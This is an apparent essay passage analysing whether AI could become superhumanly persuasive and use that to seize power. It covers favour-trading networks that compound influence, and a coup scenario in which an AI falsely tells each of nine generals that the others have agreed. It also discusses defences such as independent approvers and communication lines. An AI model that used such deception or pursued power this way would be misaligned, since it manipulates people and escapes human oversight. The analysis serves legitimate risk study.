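Great persuaders may also owe much of their success to circumstances. Famous politicians usually rise to power in one country, at a moment when many people want what they offer, and few have repeated the feat elsewhere. Sales success, too, may depend more on finding willing buyers and making many attempts than on talent. If so, an AI system that combined the skills of every great leader would still need a receptive audience.

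Evolution may also have left limited room to improve on human persuasion. People have been persuading each other for as long as they have had language, and those who believed everything they heard would have done badly. Humans may therefore be closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, which mattered little to their ancestors. But people didn't evolve to resist a persuader that knows about every subject, never gets tired, and can make 37 factual claims in 14 minutes. AI systems have already beaten champion debaters, so humans had not reached the limit in that kind of persuasion.

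### Offers that people want to accept

An AI system may be able to get people to do a great deal without changing their minds about anything important. Binder argues that honest offers, like the committee swaps Lyndon Johnson arranged, set a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become. Without tricks or emotional pressure, a system could be far more persuasive than any human, and using them could make it even more persuasive.

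Binder compares such a persuader to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and keeps a small part of the price on each trade. The firm produces nothing tangible, but traders are willing to pay it because they can buy or sell whenever they like. A persuader at the centre of a network can do the same with favours. If it has nothing a particular person wants, it may know somebody who does.

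The number of possible deals grows much faster than the number of people. Among 100 senators there are 4,950 pairs who might trade with each other. Among a million people there are about 500 billion pairs, and deals can also involve three or more people. No human could search through all these possibilities, but an AI system might search a useful fraction.

Johnson's career is also some evidence that political talent exists. Before he became Democratic leader in the Senate, the job brought plenty of blame and almost no formal authority, and the previous two leaders had lost their seats. Johnson gained great power from the same position by using it to find trades. His success also depended on having a Senate full of people with something to trade.

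This power could grow by itself. A system that solves people's problems attracts more people, who tell it what they want, which helps it find more deals. Each person might prefer that the system had less power, but anyone who refuses a good offer loses all its benefits and does almost nothing to stop the system if everyone else accepts.

Competition could limit this. Rival systems might offer people better terms, and Binder suggests that a person could use their own AI system to compare offers and negotiate. But a system with a small lead could use its profits to gain more information and extend the lead, until the others couldn't keep up.

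Binder's argument is the most convincing case for very strong AI influence because it doesn't assume an undiscovered weakness in the human mind. It does assume that the AI has good information about what people want and access to many of them. The argument doesn't cover things a person wouldn't do at any price, such as harming their child, because there is no deal for the system to find.

### Whether a slight advantage is enough

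Some people who worry about AI think it does not matter whether a system could make anyone do anything, because one only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could be dangerous. Dictators have taken over countries with human powers of persuasion. An AI system could support many ambitious people at once, then concentrate on those who made progress.

Linch considers superhuman persuasion a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely ways AI could take over. One method Linch describes is changing what people expect others to do. For example, nine generals might each be willing to join a coup only if most of the others would. A persuader could get them all to join by convincing each one, falsely at first, that the rest had agreed. It wouldn't need to change anyone's loyalties or values.

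Societies also resist: those who lose power fight back, and people learn to recognise a trick once it has worked a few times. Lenin had little success for years, until the First World War weakened the Russian state. An AI system could wait for a crisis too, but it and everyone it had recruited would have to avoid discovery in the meantime.

The value of a slight advantage depends on how many successes a plan needs. If a persuader has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, it will win a majority about 84 per cent of the time. A party contesting seats in a parliament could do very well with such an advantage. But the advantage is worth much less if one refusal can stop the plan, as with the five-member board described earlier.

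Organisations can protect themselves by requiring several people to approve anything irreversible. The protection is much weaker if one system advises all the approvers, because their decisions are no longer independent. The nine generals would be safer if they could ring each other on a line the persuader didn't control.

Because AI research has been speeding up, Linch now thinks companies are somewhat less likely to develop or deploy superhumanly persuasive AI before AI systems can do all of that research themselves. By then, a system seeking power might have easier ways to get it than persuading people.
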